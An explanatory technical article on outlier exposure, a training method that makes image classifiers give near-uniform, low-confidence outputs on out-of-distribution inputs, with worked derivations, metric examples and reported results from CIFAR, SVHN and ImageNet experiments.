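# Outlier exposure: training a single network to give low confidence on out-of-distribution inputs

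## Why does a classifier need to be taught when it does not know?

Outlier exposure trains a neural network classifier to give low confidence to inputs that belong to none of its classes. The network learns to classify labelled examples, while an extra loss term pushes its predictions on outside data towards equal probability for every class. Low confidence can then serve as a warning, for example to send a scan to a doctor instead of printing a diagnosis. The name comes from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018). Lee, Lee and colleagues had already trained classifiers with essentially the same loss in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017).

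Ordinary training does not teach a classifier to signal when it does not know, because it assumes that every future input will come from the same source as the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption. Data from that source are in-distribution. An input from any other source is out-of-distribution (OOD), and in most of this research it belongs to none of the known classes. For example, an animal classifier will sooner or later receive a picture of a car, and it will return the name of an animal.

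### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier with K classes produces K real numbers, one per class, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If $f_y(x)$ is the logit of class y for input x, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

A classifier with three classes, cat, dog and truck, might output logits of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are 94%, 5% and 2% after rounding. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for a single labelled example is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The loss is about 0.07 if the picture shows a cat and about 4.1 if it shows a truck.

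The K probabilities always sum to one, so the network has to divide all of its probability among the known classes and cannot assign any to "something else". The closest substitute is a uniform output, which gives each class probability 1/K and requires all the logits to be equal. Nothing in the cross-entropy loss on labelled examples pushes the logits towards being equal. The loss keeps falling as the correct logit rises further above the others, and it does not constrain the network's output on inputs outside the training data.

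Two properties of softmax make the problem worse. First, the exponential magnifies small differences, so doubling the three logits above to 8, 2 and 0 raises the cat's probability from 94% to 99.7%. Second, softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Logits of 1, −2 and −3 give the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0, although every class has a lower score. A network could therefore give every class a low score on an unfamiliar picture and still assign one of them a probability of 94%.

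One could add an extra output for "none of these", usually called a reject class. It would need training examples too, so outside data would still be necessary.

### High confidence on noise and on house numbers

Later authors most often cite an example from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, until it misread only 1.7% of the test digits. When they fed it random Gaussian noise, its average confidence in whichever digit it picked was 91%. The average was 92% on typeface characters from another dataset and 87% on shrunken black-and-white photographs.

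*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a larger network. The classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. It assigned a confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a picture of a house number. A score computed from the logits (the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials) separated the two images more clearly, at 11.19 for the first and 7.11 for the second. This is a single pair, picked to illustrate the point, but it shows how softmax can discard a difference that is present in the logits.

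### Softmax confidence as a detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed comparing the softmax confidence, the largest of the K probabilities, with a threshold. The detector accepts an input above the threshold as in-distribution and flags an input below it. This can work even though 91% is misleading as a statement of certainty, because genuine digits tend to receive still higher values and the detector only needs the ordering. Researchers still use this method as the baseline for nearly everything else. They usually set the threshold from in-distribution data alone, choosing the value that accepts a given share of familiar inputs, often 95%.

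Two numbers recur in the evaluation of such detectors, and a made-up example shows how each works. Suppose a classifier processes 20 in-distribution images and 20 outliers, with these confidences:

| Softmax confidence | In-distribution images | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 or more | 12 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| below 0.50 | 0 | 18 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that the detector rates a random outlier as more unusual than a random in-distribution input. With 20 outliers and 20 in-distribution images, there are 400 pairs to compare. Twelve of the in-distribution images get higher confidence than all 20 outliers (240 pairs), and the other eight each get higher confidence than 18 (144 pairs). The AUROC is therefore 384/400, or 96%, compared with 50% for guessing.

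FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Researchers disagree about which group is "positive", so the same detector and data can give two different values. Most later papers, including that of Liu and colleagues, set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and count the outliers it also accepts. In the example, a threshold of 0.80 accepts 19 of the 20 familiar images and two outliers, so FPR95 is 10%. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich instead set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of outliers, and count the in-distribution inputs it wrongly flags. Catching 19 of the 20 outliers means flagging everything up to 0.92, including eight familiar images, so FPR95 is 40%.

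The first convention has become common enough that *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) presents it as the conventional evaluation, and *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) gives the same formula. Lee and colleagues also use that threshold but report the share of outliers caught, which is 100% minus the FPR95. Some recent work differs, notably the benchmark by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) in *OpenOOD v1.5*, which treats outliers as positive. These differences make results harder to compare across papers. For plain softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 34.9% and Liu and colleagues report 51.0%. They used different test outliers and counted different errors, so the gap is little evidence of whose network was better. The choice of convention does not affect AUROC,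 because swapping the two groups and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 90% for the baseline on the noise images that received 91% confidence. With their CIFAR-10 classifier, the baseline reached an AUROC of 95% on photographs of scenes. Lee and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on scenes, using a 13-layer network, but measured an AUROC of 40.7%, which is worse than guessing. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the detector caught 14% of the outliers. The two results are not a controlled comparison, because the scene pictures came from different collections and Lee's network was less accurate (80%, against 95%). They still support Lee and colleagues' main complaint about thresholding a finished network, that its success depends on how the network happened to be trained.

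### Near outliers, far outliers and changed conditions

Outliers differ a great deal in difficulty. Near outliers resemble the known classes closely, and far outliers plainly do not. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, draws the line by the kind of change involved: near outliers differ from the training data only in what they depict, while far outliers also differ obviously in how they look. The labels describe a pair of datasets, and the same few image sets keep turning up in one role or another:

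- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes.
- CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 classes. None coincides with a class of CIFAR-10, though some come close: CIFAR-10 has trucks and CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks.
- SVHN consists of about 630,000 small colour images of house numbers, sorted by digit.
- 80 Million Tiny Images is a huge collection of 32-pixel pictures scraped from the web. Both CIFAR sets came out of it, so Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images before using it as outside data.
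- ImageNet, in its standard version, has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A larger version covers about 22,000 categories, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version with 200.
- OpenImages is a large collection of photographs; a hand-picked part of it, OpenImage-O, supplies test outliers for ImageNet classifiers.

For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near outliers, and handwritten digits, SVHN, textures and scenes as far ones. Softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 88.0% on the near group and 90.7% on the far group. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the far group was harder to detect, with an AUROC of 77.8% against 80.3% for the near group. On ImageNet, the AUROC was 76.0% for the near group and 85.2% for the far group, but the researchers had sorted those outliers by how hard they were to detect, so some gap was bound to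 appear.

Inputs can differ from the training data because they belong to a new class, or because of covariate shift, where the input looks different but its correct label stays the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) contrasts a system that encounters a bicycle, a category it has never learned, with one that encounters familiar categories at night. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a model should make no prediction when given a new class. Under covariate shift, a good classifier should still predict the correct label, such as "dog" for a blurry image of a dog.

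Softmax confidence does not reliably separate new classes from unfamiliar-looking images of known ones. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the ImageNet classes to the in-distribution test set, its AUROC on near outliers fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. They regard this as a fault, since the detector is rejecting images the classifier is supposed to handle. But the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 54% on the widened test set, so much of the low confidence was probably warranted. Whether flagging a blurry dog is an error depends on whether the detector is meant to find new classes or likely misclassifications.

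### Three ways to respond

The most popular response is to leave the trained network unchanged and look for a better score. Softmax confidence is the simplest of these post-hoc scores, and the logit-based score of Liu and colleagues is another. According to *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), the usual reasons for preferring them are that they need no retraining or outside data, work with any model, and don't change its accuracy on the known classes. Lee and colleagues ran into their weakness, which is that if the network has mapped outliers and familiar inputs to the same place, no later calculation can separate them.

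Another approach is to compare the predictions of several separately trained networks, which tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on strange ones. Their disagreement therefore signals uncertainty. Bayesian methods similarly average over many plausible settings of one network's weights. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, rate ensembles of separately trained networks as the standard for quality, but an ensemble of M networks, commonly five, takes M times as much computation to train and run, and M times the storage. Monte Carlo dropout, a less demanding variant, trains a single network and switches off random units at test time, but it still needs several passes for each input.

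Outlier exposure belongs to the third family, which adds outside data to the training of a single network. Lee and colleagues said they chose this approach because ensembles and Bayesian models require more computation. The extra work happens during training. Afterwards, each input needs only one forward pass through one model, and the detector can be the same softmax threshold as before. The approach can also be combined with the others, by applying a better score to the retrained network or by training several such networks.

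A drawback of outlier exposure is that it depends on the outside data. *RankOOD* (2025) describes such methods as often the strongest, but at risk of overfitting to the particular outliers used in training. Researchers therefore distinguish auxiliary outliers, used in training, from test outliers, used to measure detection, and try to keep the two disjoint. This is easy to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that the two sets shared categories in the first version of their own benchmark, which turned the detection of unknowns into ordinary supervised classification.

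## How does the training objective work?

If $p(k \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives class k on input x, outlier exposure minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(k \mid x')\Big]$$

Each $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, averaged over the labelled data. The second is averaged over the auxiliary outliers, which need no labels. It is also a cross-entropy, but its target is the uniform output, so it averages the negative logarithms of all K class probabilities instead of using only the correct class's probability. The outlier weight λ sets how much the second term counts. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images.

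### The lowest possible loss

With K classes, the lowest possible loss on outliers is log K rather than zero, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. The network reaches this minimum when it gives every class the same probability. With four classes, each probability is 1/4 and minus its logarithm is 1.39, so the average over the classes is also 1.39. Any uneven output has a higher loss, because minus the logarithm rises steeply as a probability approaches zero, and this increase outweighs the decrease for the favoured class. An outlier loss that levels off near 2.3 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, is therefore a sign of success.

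The excess over log K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform output u to the prediction p. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Its definition gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, p) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\log\frac{1/K}{p(k \mid x')} = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(k \mid x')$$

so the outlier loss equals the KL divergence plus log K. The constant has no effect on training. Lee and colleagues wrote the term as a KL divergence and Hendrycks and colleagues wrote it as a cross-entropy, but the two losses train the same network.

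*Effects of Common Regularization Techniques on Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses the same identity to explain label smoothing, a common training technique that mixes a little of the uniform output into the target of every labelled example. Label smoothing makes a network less confident on the known classes as well. Outlier exposure applies the uniform target only to outside data.

### What one update does

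Training computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the network changes, and then moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For the logits the gradient is simple. Substituting the softmax formula into the outlier loss gives

$$\log\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f_i(x')} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}f_i(x')$$

and the derivative with respect to the logit of class k is $p(k \mid x') - 1/K$. An update lowers the logit of any class with a probability above 1/K and raises the logit of any class below it. The loss on labelled examples has the same structure, prediction minus target, except that the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest.

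Suppose that a four-class network receives an outlier and outputs logits of 4, 1, 0 and −1. The table follows one step of size 1, applied directly to the logits with λ = 1:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Probability | 0.930 | 0.046 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| Gradient | 0.68 | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.24 |
| Logit after the step | 3.32 | 1.20 | 0.23 | −0.76 |
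| Probability after the step | 0.845 | 0.102 | 0.039 | 0.014 |

The loss falls from 3.07 to 2.49; its minimum is 1.39. Three more steps of the same size lower the confidence to 49%. By the fourth step, the probability of class 2 has passed 25%, so its logit starts to fall as well.

If the same picture had been a labelled example of class 1, the gradient on the first logit would have been only −0.07. A confident mistake on an outlier therefore produces a gradient about ten times as large as that from a labelled example the network already gets right. This is probably part of why brief fine-tuning can change a classifier's behaviour on outliers so much.

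An alternative is to maximise the entropy of the prediction, which measures how evenly the probability is spread and is also highest at the uniform output. In the example, the gradient on the top logit would then have magnitude 0.22 instead of 0.68, and it would shrink towards zero as the confidence approached 100%. With the outlier exposure loss, the magnitude instead grows towards 1 − 1/K, so it is largest for the outliers with the most confident predictions.

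Each update changes the network's weights, which all inputs share. A step that lowers confidence on one outlier therefore also changes the output for images that the network processes in a similar way. This can lower confidence on outliers that were never in the training data. It can also lower confidence on images of the known classes, which is why training must still include labelled examples.

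Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AOE* that uniform targets shrink the gap between every pair of logits. They see this as a flaw because it erases the information that a school bus resembles a truck more than a cat.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection*, object to the negative entries in the gradient. They argue that raising the logits of unlikely classes makes it easier to mistake the outlier for one of them. The objection seems weak when the detector uses softmax confidence. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so lowering one logit gives the same probabilities as raising all the others by the same amount, and the gradient of any loss computed from those probabilities must sum to zero. The objection could matter more for a score that depends on the overall level of the logits, such as the logarithm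 of the sum of their exponentials. But in the example, that score also moves in the right direction, from 4.07 to 3.49.

Wu and colleagues are also concerned about where outliers end up inside the network. The last layer computes the logits from a list of numbers called features, and the outlier loss moves an outlier's features away from the favoured class and towards the others. In their two-dimensional simulation with two classes, outliers drifted into the space between the classes and could mix with known examples on the way. The classifier would then need to give high confidence to known examples and low confidence to outliers with similar features. The simulation illustrates a possible problem but doesn't show how often it occurs, because it moved the features directly and a deep network has many more dimensions in which to keep the two groups apart.

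Wu and colleagues write the gradient with an extra factor of K, which corresponds to adding up the K logarithms instead of averaging them. With ten classes, the same λ would then make the outlier term ten times as strong as averaging would.

### Where the idea came from

Training a classifier on junk inputs so that it learns to reject them is older than deep learning. *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"* (Bromley and Denker, 1993) applied the method to digit recognition. Classifiers with an extra class for background or garbage are even older. The new idea in 2017 and 2018 was to train for a uniform output over the known classes instead of adding an extra class.

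Lee and colleagues called their version the confidence loss and wrote β for the weight. They noted that other researchers had recently used a similar KL term for different purposes, but those researchers already had the data they needed for it. Lee and colleagues had to find outliers, and the space of possible outliers is too large to cover. They therefore generated images close to the training data with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. They trained the generator to produce images that resemble the training data but on which the classifier's output is nearly uniform. These two goals conflict, so the generated images lie at the edge of the training distribution. They trained the classifier and the GAN alternately, each against the latest version of the other.

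The 13-layer CIFAR-10 network now detected 39.1% of scene photographs, up from 14% after ordinary training. With an SVHN classifier, the share rose from 46.3% to 98.9%. These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each set of test outliers to choose β, the batch size and the learning rate, and they reported the best test result for each method. A deployed system would not have examples of the outliers it will meet.

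Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, arrived at the same outlier term, with the weight fixed at one, and called it the entropic open-set loss. They reasoned that if nothing is known about how an input relates to the classes, the output should have the highest possible entropy. They trained a small network to classify MNIST digits, used handwritten Latin letters as auxiliary outliers, and tested it on characters from the Devanagari script. Average entropy on Devanagari was 0.32 with ordinary training and 1.98 with the new loss, out of a possible 2.30, while on digits it rose only from 0.015 to 0.050.

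The network did this largely by shrinking its features. The average length of its feature vectors fell from 32.3 to 1.5 on Devanagari characters and from 94.9 to 50.1 on digits. Dhamija and colleagues had expected something like this because, when the last layer has no constant terms, features of zero make every logit zero and the output exactly uniform. In Wu and colleagues' simulation, the output became uniform in a different way, through drift between classes.

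Dhamija and colleagues also measured the share of known inputs that the network both accepted and classified correctly when the threshold let through 1% of unknown inputs. With digits as the known inputs and Devanagari characters as the unknown ones, the share rose from 8% to 96%. Results were mixed for a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, with half of the CIFAR-100 categories as auxiliary outliers. The share rose from 23% to 35% when the unknown inputs came from the other half of CIFAR-100, but fell from 46% to 43% when they were house numbers.

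Hendrycks and colleagues took the loss from Lee and colleagues but changed the data to large collections of real images, which they found worked better than generated ones. They also required the test outliers to stay unknown, so a single network had to handle all of them and its settings could not depend on any of them. They chose λ using artificial outliers such as noise, scrambled images and blends of two training images.

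### The training recipe

The method needs little change to an ordinary training program. Each step does the following:

1. Draw one batch of labelled examples and one batch of auxiliary outliers.
2. Run both through the network.
3. Average the cross-entropy over the labelled batch and the uniform loss over the outlier batch.
4. Add the two averages, with the second multiplied by λ, and update the weights.

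The in-distribution and outlier batches can differ in size. Lee and colleagues chose between batches of 64 and 128. Hendrycks and colleagues used 512 outliers per step for a scene classifier trained on the Places365 photograph dataset. Because the program averages the loss over each batch separately, a larger outlier batch gives a less noisy estimate of the outlier loss without giving the outliers more weight.

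This is no longer true if the program mixes labelled images and outliers in the same batch. *Outlier Exposure*, a worked example from the pytorch-ood code library, combines the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with about 300,000 outliers and shuffles them into batches of 64, so an average batch has about nine labelled images and 55 outliers. The default weight on the outlier term in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.oe* is 0.5, but if the loss is an average over the whole mixed batch, the outlier term counts as much as it would with separate batches and λ = 3.

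Hendrycks and colleagues mostly fine-tuned networks that they had already trained. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, they first trained a 40-layer Wide Residual Network, a standard image classifier of the time, for 100 epochs, or passes through the labelled data. They then trained a copy for 10 more epochs with the outlier term added, starting from a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the original. They fine-tuned the Places365 classifier this way for only five epochs. Training does not have to use all the outlier data, and the experiments often used only around 1% of the 80 Million Tiny Images.

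Training with outliers from the start takes more time and sometimes more memory, but in their CIFAR-10 comparison it worked better:

| CIFAR-10 network | Classification error | FPR95 (in-distribution images flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| No outlier exposure | 5.16% | 34.94% |
| Fine-tuned with outliers | 5.27% | 9.50% |
| Trained with outliers from the start | 4.26% | 6.15% |

The improvement in classification error may not be typical. Wan and colleagues trained a different network for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, and its error was 5.4% with outlier exposure and 4.9% without. They also used different auxiliary outliers, so the two comparisons don't directly contradict each other.

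Anyone repeating the 2018 experiments also has to replace the main outlier set, 80 Million Tiny Images. The dataset is no longer on its original website, according to pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.tinyimages*, but copies still circulate. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich offer a cleaned subset of 300,000 images on their code page, *outlier exposure*. They removed images that belong to the CIFAR classes or to the categories of two scene datasets, and images with divisive metadata.

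When some classes are much more common than others, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest replacing the uniform target of 1/K with the class frequencies, because a classifier with no information about an input should fall back on the base rates. The gradient on each logit then becomes the predicted probability minus the frequency of that class. If 90% of a hospital's scans are healthy, the target would be 90% "healthy" and 10% "diseased". An outlier whose prediction matches this target exactly has a softmax confidence of 90%, so a confidence threshold could miss it. A better score would measure the prediction's distance from the class frequencies. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the uniform target for their own datasets, where it worked well enough.

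At test time, the detector can score an input by its softmax confidence or by the training loss, which is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's prediction. It flags inputs whose score is low. The two scores can disagree. For example, the outputs (0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.40, 0.40, 0.19, 0.01) have the same softmax confidence, but their cross-entropies are 1.44 and 2.02. The first output looks like an outlier because it is close to uniform, while the second looks more like a known image that could belong to either of two classes.

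Hendrycks and colleagues found that the cross-entropy score helped most when there were many classes. It reduced the average FPR95 from 9.5% to 9.0% on CIFAR-10, from 38.5% to 33.3% on CIFAR-100, from 14.0% to 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet and from 28.2% to 19.6% on Places365. In the most extreme case, the AUROC of a Tiny ImageNet classifier against Gaussian noise rose from 76.5% to 97.1%. The fine-tuned network's outputs already distinguished the noise from real images, but softmax confidence did not reflect much of that difference.

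### The image experiments of 2018

The main experiment compared five classifiers before and after fine-tuning, with softmax confidence as the score both times. Hendrycks and colleagues used the 80 Million Tiny Images as auxiliary outliers for SVHN and the two CIFAR sets. For Tiny ImageNet and Places365 they used the large version of ImageNet, without the images of the standard version. They tested each classifier on eight or nine sets of outliers, including noise, coloured blobs, textures, scenes and objects, with one outlier for every five in-distribution images. FPR95 here counts wrongly flagged in-distribution images, and the results are averages over the test sets and over ten runs:

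| Training set | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

The gains are large, even on some outliers very unlike the auxiliary ones. The SVHN classifier was trained with only natural photographs as outliers, yet its FPR95 fell from 11.4% to 0.3% on icons and emojis and from 6.4% to 0.1% on photographed letters.

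The averages include several artificial image sets that were easy for some of the classifiers. Without the two kinds of noise and the blobs, the FPR95 for CIFAR-10 still falls from 40% to 15%, so the result there is solid. For CIFAR-100 it falls from 70% to 53%, a much smaller improvement than in the table's averages.

Some near outliers hardly became easier to detect. AUROC rose from 75.4% to 75.7% for the CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, and from 61.5% to 63.1% for the Places365 classifier tested on 69 other scene categories, where the FPR95 stayed above 87%. But the FPR95 fell from 43.5% to 28.0% for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100, and from 67.3% to 11.6% for the Tiny ImageNet classifier tested on other ImageNet classes. In the Tiny ImageNet case, the auxiliary outliers came from the same large collection as the test outliers, though they were different images, and this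 may have made the task easier.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a network without residual connections and again found improvements on all four datasets they tested. The FPR95 fell from 28.4% to 14.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.5% to 43.3% on CIFAR-100.

Hendrycks and colleagues define outlier exposure more broadly than the formula at the start of this section, as any extra loss on outliers that suits the detector. In one test, they used a network with a separate output that estimates its confidence. Training that output to give low values on outliers reduced the FPR95 from 38.7% to 20.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.9% to 20.1% on Tiny ImageNet. In another test, they used a model that estimates how probable an image is, without classifying it. After training on CIFAR-10, the model assigned higher probabilities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, and its AUROC was 15.8%. They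 then added a loss that penalised the model unless it assigned outliers lower probabilities than CIFAR-10 images by a set margin, and the AUROC rose to 75.8%.

The size of these gains depends on the networks and test sets used at the time. *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* reports that Hendrycks and colleagues could not get the method to work on standard ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 224×224-pixel images, although it had worked on the 64×64-pixel images of Tiny ImageNet. In 2026 experiments by Wan and colleagues with 200 ImageNet classes, plain outlier exposure raised the AUROC on near outliers from 83.3% to 84.5% but lowered it on far outliers from 90.1% to 88.2%.

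### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence should be correct. Researchers usually measure this on in-distribution data alone. Hendrycks and colleagues used equal numbers of in-distribution images and outliers, and counted every prediction on an outlier as wrong because the correct answer is not among the classes. They sorted the predictions by confidence into groups of about 100, compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct predictions, and combined the differences into a root-mean-square error.

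The baseline classifier and the network trained with outlier exposure both used temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the logits by a constant chosen on held-out labelled examples. Outlier exposure reduced the calibration error from 22.3% to 4.8% on SVHN, from 19.4% to 9.3% on CIFAR-10, from 14.7% to 8.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 12.0% to 6.9% on Tiny ImageNet.

Much of this improvement follows from the design of the test. When half of the inputs are outliers and every outlier counts as a mistake, any method that lowers confidence on outliers will reduce the error. The benefit would probably be smaller with fewer outliers, and the experiment does not show that confidence on known classes became more accurate. The mix is still defensible for a system likely to receive many unfamiliar inputs, because temperature scaling on labelled data does not specifically address them.

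Even a perfectly uniform output is slightly overconfident by this measure. With ten classes the softmax confidence cannot go below 10%, while the accuracy on outliers is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also tested a rescaled confidence,

$$\frac{\max_k p(k \mid x) - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

which turns a confidence of 1/K into 0 and leaves a confidence of 1 unchanged. With outlier exposure, this reduced the calibration error on CIFAR-10 further, from 9.3% to 6.7%. Without outlier exposure the rescaled error was still 17.8%, because subtracting the floor does little for a network whose confidence on outliers is far above it.

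## What does the trained network's confidence measure?

After outlier exposure, the network's confidence combines how clearly the input belongs to one class with how much it resembles the in-distribution data rather than the auxiliary outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) derives a formula for how the objective combines the two in an ideal network. The formula explains which inputs the method can and can't separate.

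### The best possible output

Let $p(x \mid i)$ be the density of in-distribution data at an input x, and $p(x \mid o)$ the density of auxiliary outliers there. Let $p(k \mid x, i)$ be the true probability of class k for an in-distribution input x, and $q_k$ the probability that the network outputs. An ideal network can choose its output at every input separately, so it is enough to minimise the contribution of a single x to the loss:

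$$-p(x \mid i)\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k \mid x, i)\log q_k \;-\; \lambda\, p(x \mid o)\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\log q_k$$

Dividing by $p(x \mid i) + \lambda\, p(x \mid o)$ doesn't move the minimum, and it turns the two weights into probabilities that sum to one. The weight on the classification term becomes

$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid i)}{p(x \mid i) + \lambda\, p(x \mid o)}$$

This is Bayes' rule for the probability that x is in-distribution when outliers are λ times as common as in-distribution inputs. The outlier weight λ therefore acts as the prior odds that an input is an outlier. With λ = 0.5, the network's confidence corresponds to a mix of one outlier for every two in-distribution inputs, regardless of the sizes of the two datasets.

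What remains is a single cross-entropy between the network's output and a mixed target. Cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the target, so the best possible output is

$$q_k = p(i \mid x)\,p(k \mid x, i) + \frac{1 - p(i \mid x)}{K}$$

The ideal network's output is therefore a weighted average of its class prediction and the uniform distribution, and the uniform distribution gets more weight the more x resembles the auxiliary outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues derive the same formula using Lagrange multipliers.

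Suppose that there are ten classes and that the most likely class has a true probability of 0.9. The softmax confidence of the ideal network is then:

| In-distribution density : outlier density | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 : 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 : 100 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The choice of λ matters mainly for inputs that could plausibly come from either source. Where one density is a hundred times the other, the two densities almost entirely determine the network's confidence.

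The uniform part adds the same amount to every class's probability, so the most likely class stays the same and an ideal network loses no accuracy. But the difference between any two class probabilities is multiplied by $p(i \mid x)$, which is close to zero for a clear outlier. The output then no longer shows which classes the outlier resembles, information that Wan and colleagues want to keep.

### Three scores and their rankings

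Other ways of training on outliers estimate the same two ingredients. One could train a binary discriminator, which only separates in-distribution data from auxiliary outliers and ignores the classes. Its ideal output is $p(i \mid x)$. A classifier with a reject class ideally gives that class a probability of $1 - p(i \mid x)$, and gives each known class $p(i \mid x)\,p(k \mid x, i)$. Writing $m(x)$ for the largest of the true class probabilities $p(k \mid x, i)$, Bitterwolf and colleagues compare three scores:

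$$s_1 = p(i \mid x), \qquad s_2 = p(i \mid x)\,m(x), \qquad s_3 = p(i \mid x)\Big[m(x) - \frac{1}{K}\Big] + \frac{1}{K}$$

The discriminator's output and one minus the reject-class probability both equal s1. In a reject-class network, the largest probability among the known classes is s2, which is the probability that the input is in-distribution and the predicted class is correct. Softmax confidence after outlier exposure is s3, which exceeds s2 by $(1 - p(i \mid x))/K$.

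Liu and colleagues also trained networks on outliers, pushing their logit-based score above one margin for in-distribution data and below another for outliers. The ideal value of that score increases linearly with $p(i \mid x)$, so it ranks inputs exactly as s1 does.

AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the ranking. Two scores give identical results on every possible pair of datasets if, and only if, each is a strictly increasing function of the other. That holds for s1, s2 and s3 when $m(x)$ is the same for every input, for instance when every image has one certain label. Otherwise all three can disagree, as these made-up inputs show for ten classes:

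| Input | $p(i \mid x)$ | $m(x)$ | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: familiar but very ambiguous | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.195 |
| B: probably an outlier, but would clearly fit one class | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.235 |
| C: in between | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

From most to least familiar, s1 gives the order A, C, B, s2 gives C, A, B, and s3 gives C, B, A. Subtracting 1/K makes s3 depend more on the class prediction than s2 does.

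If the test outliers come from the same source as the auxiliary ones, s1 is the best possible score, and the class information in s2 and s3 only distorts it. In practice the sources usually differ. $p(i \mid x)$ may then be unreliable, and the class information can help. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s2 as the safest choice when the outliers are unknown, although the methods performed similarly in most of their experiments.

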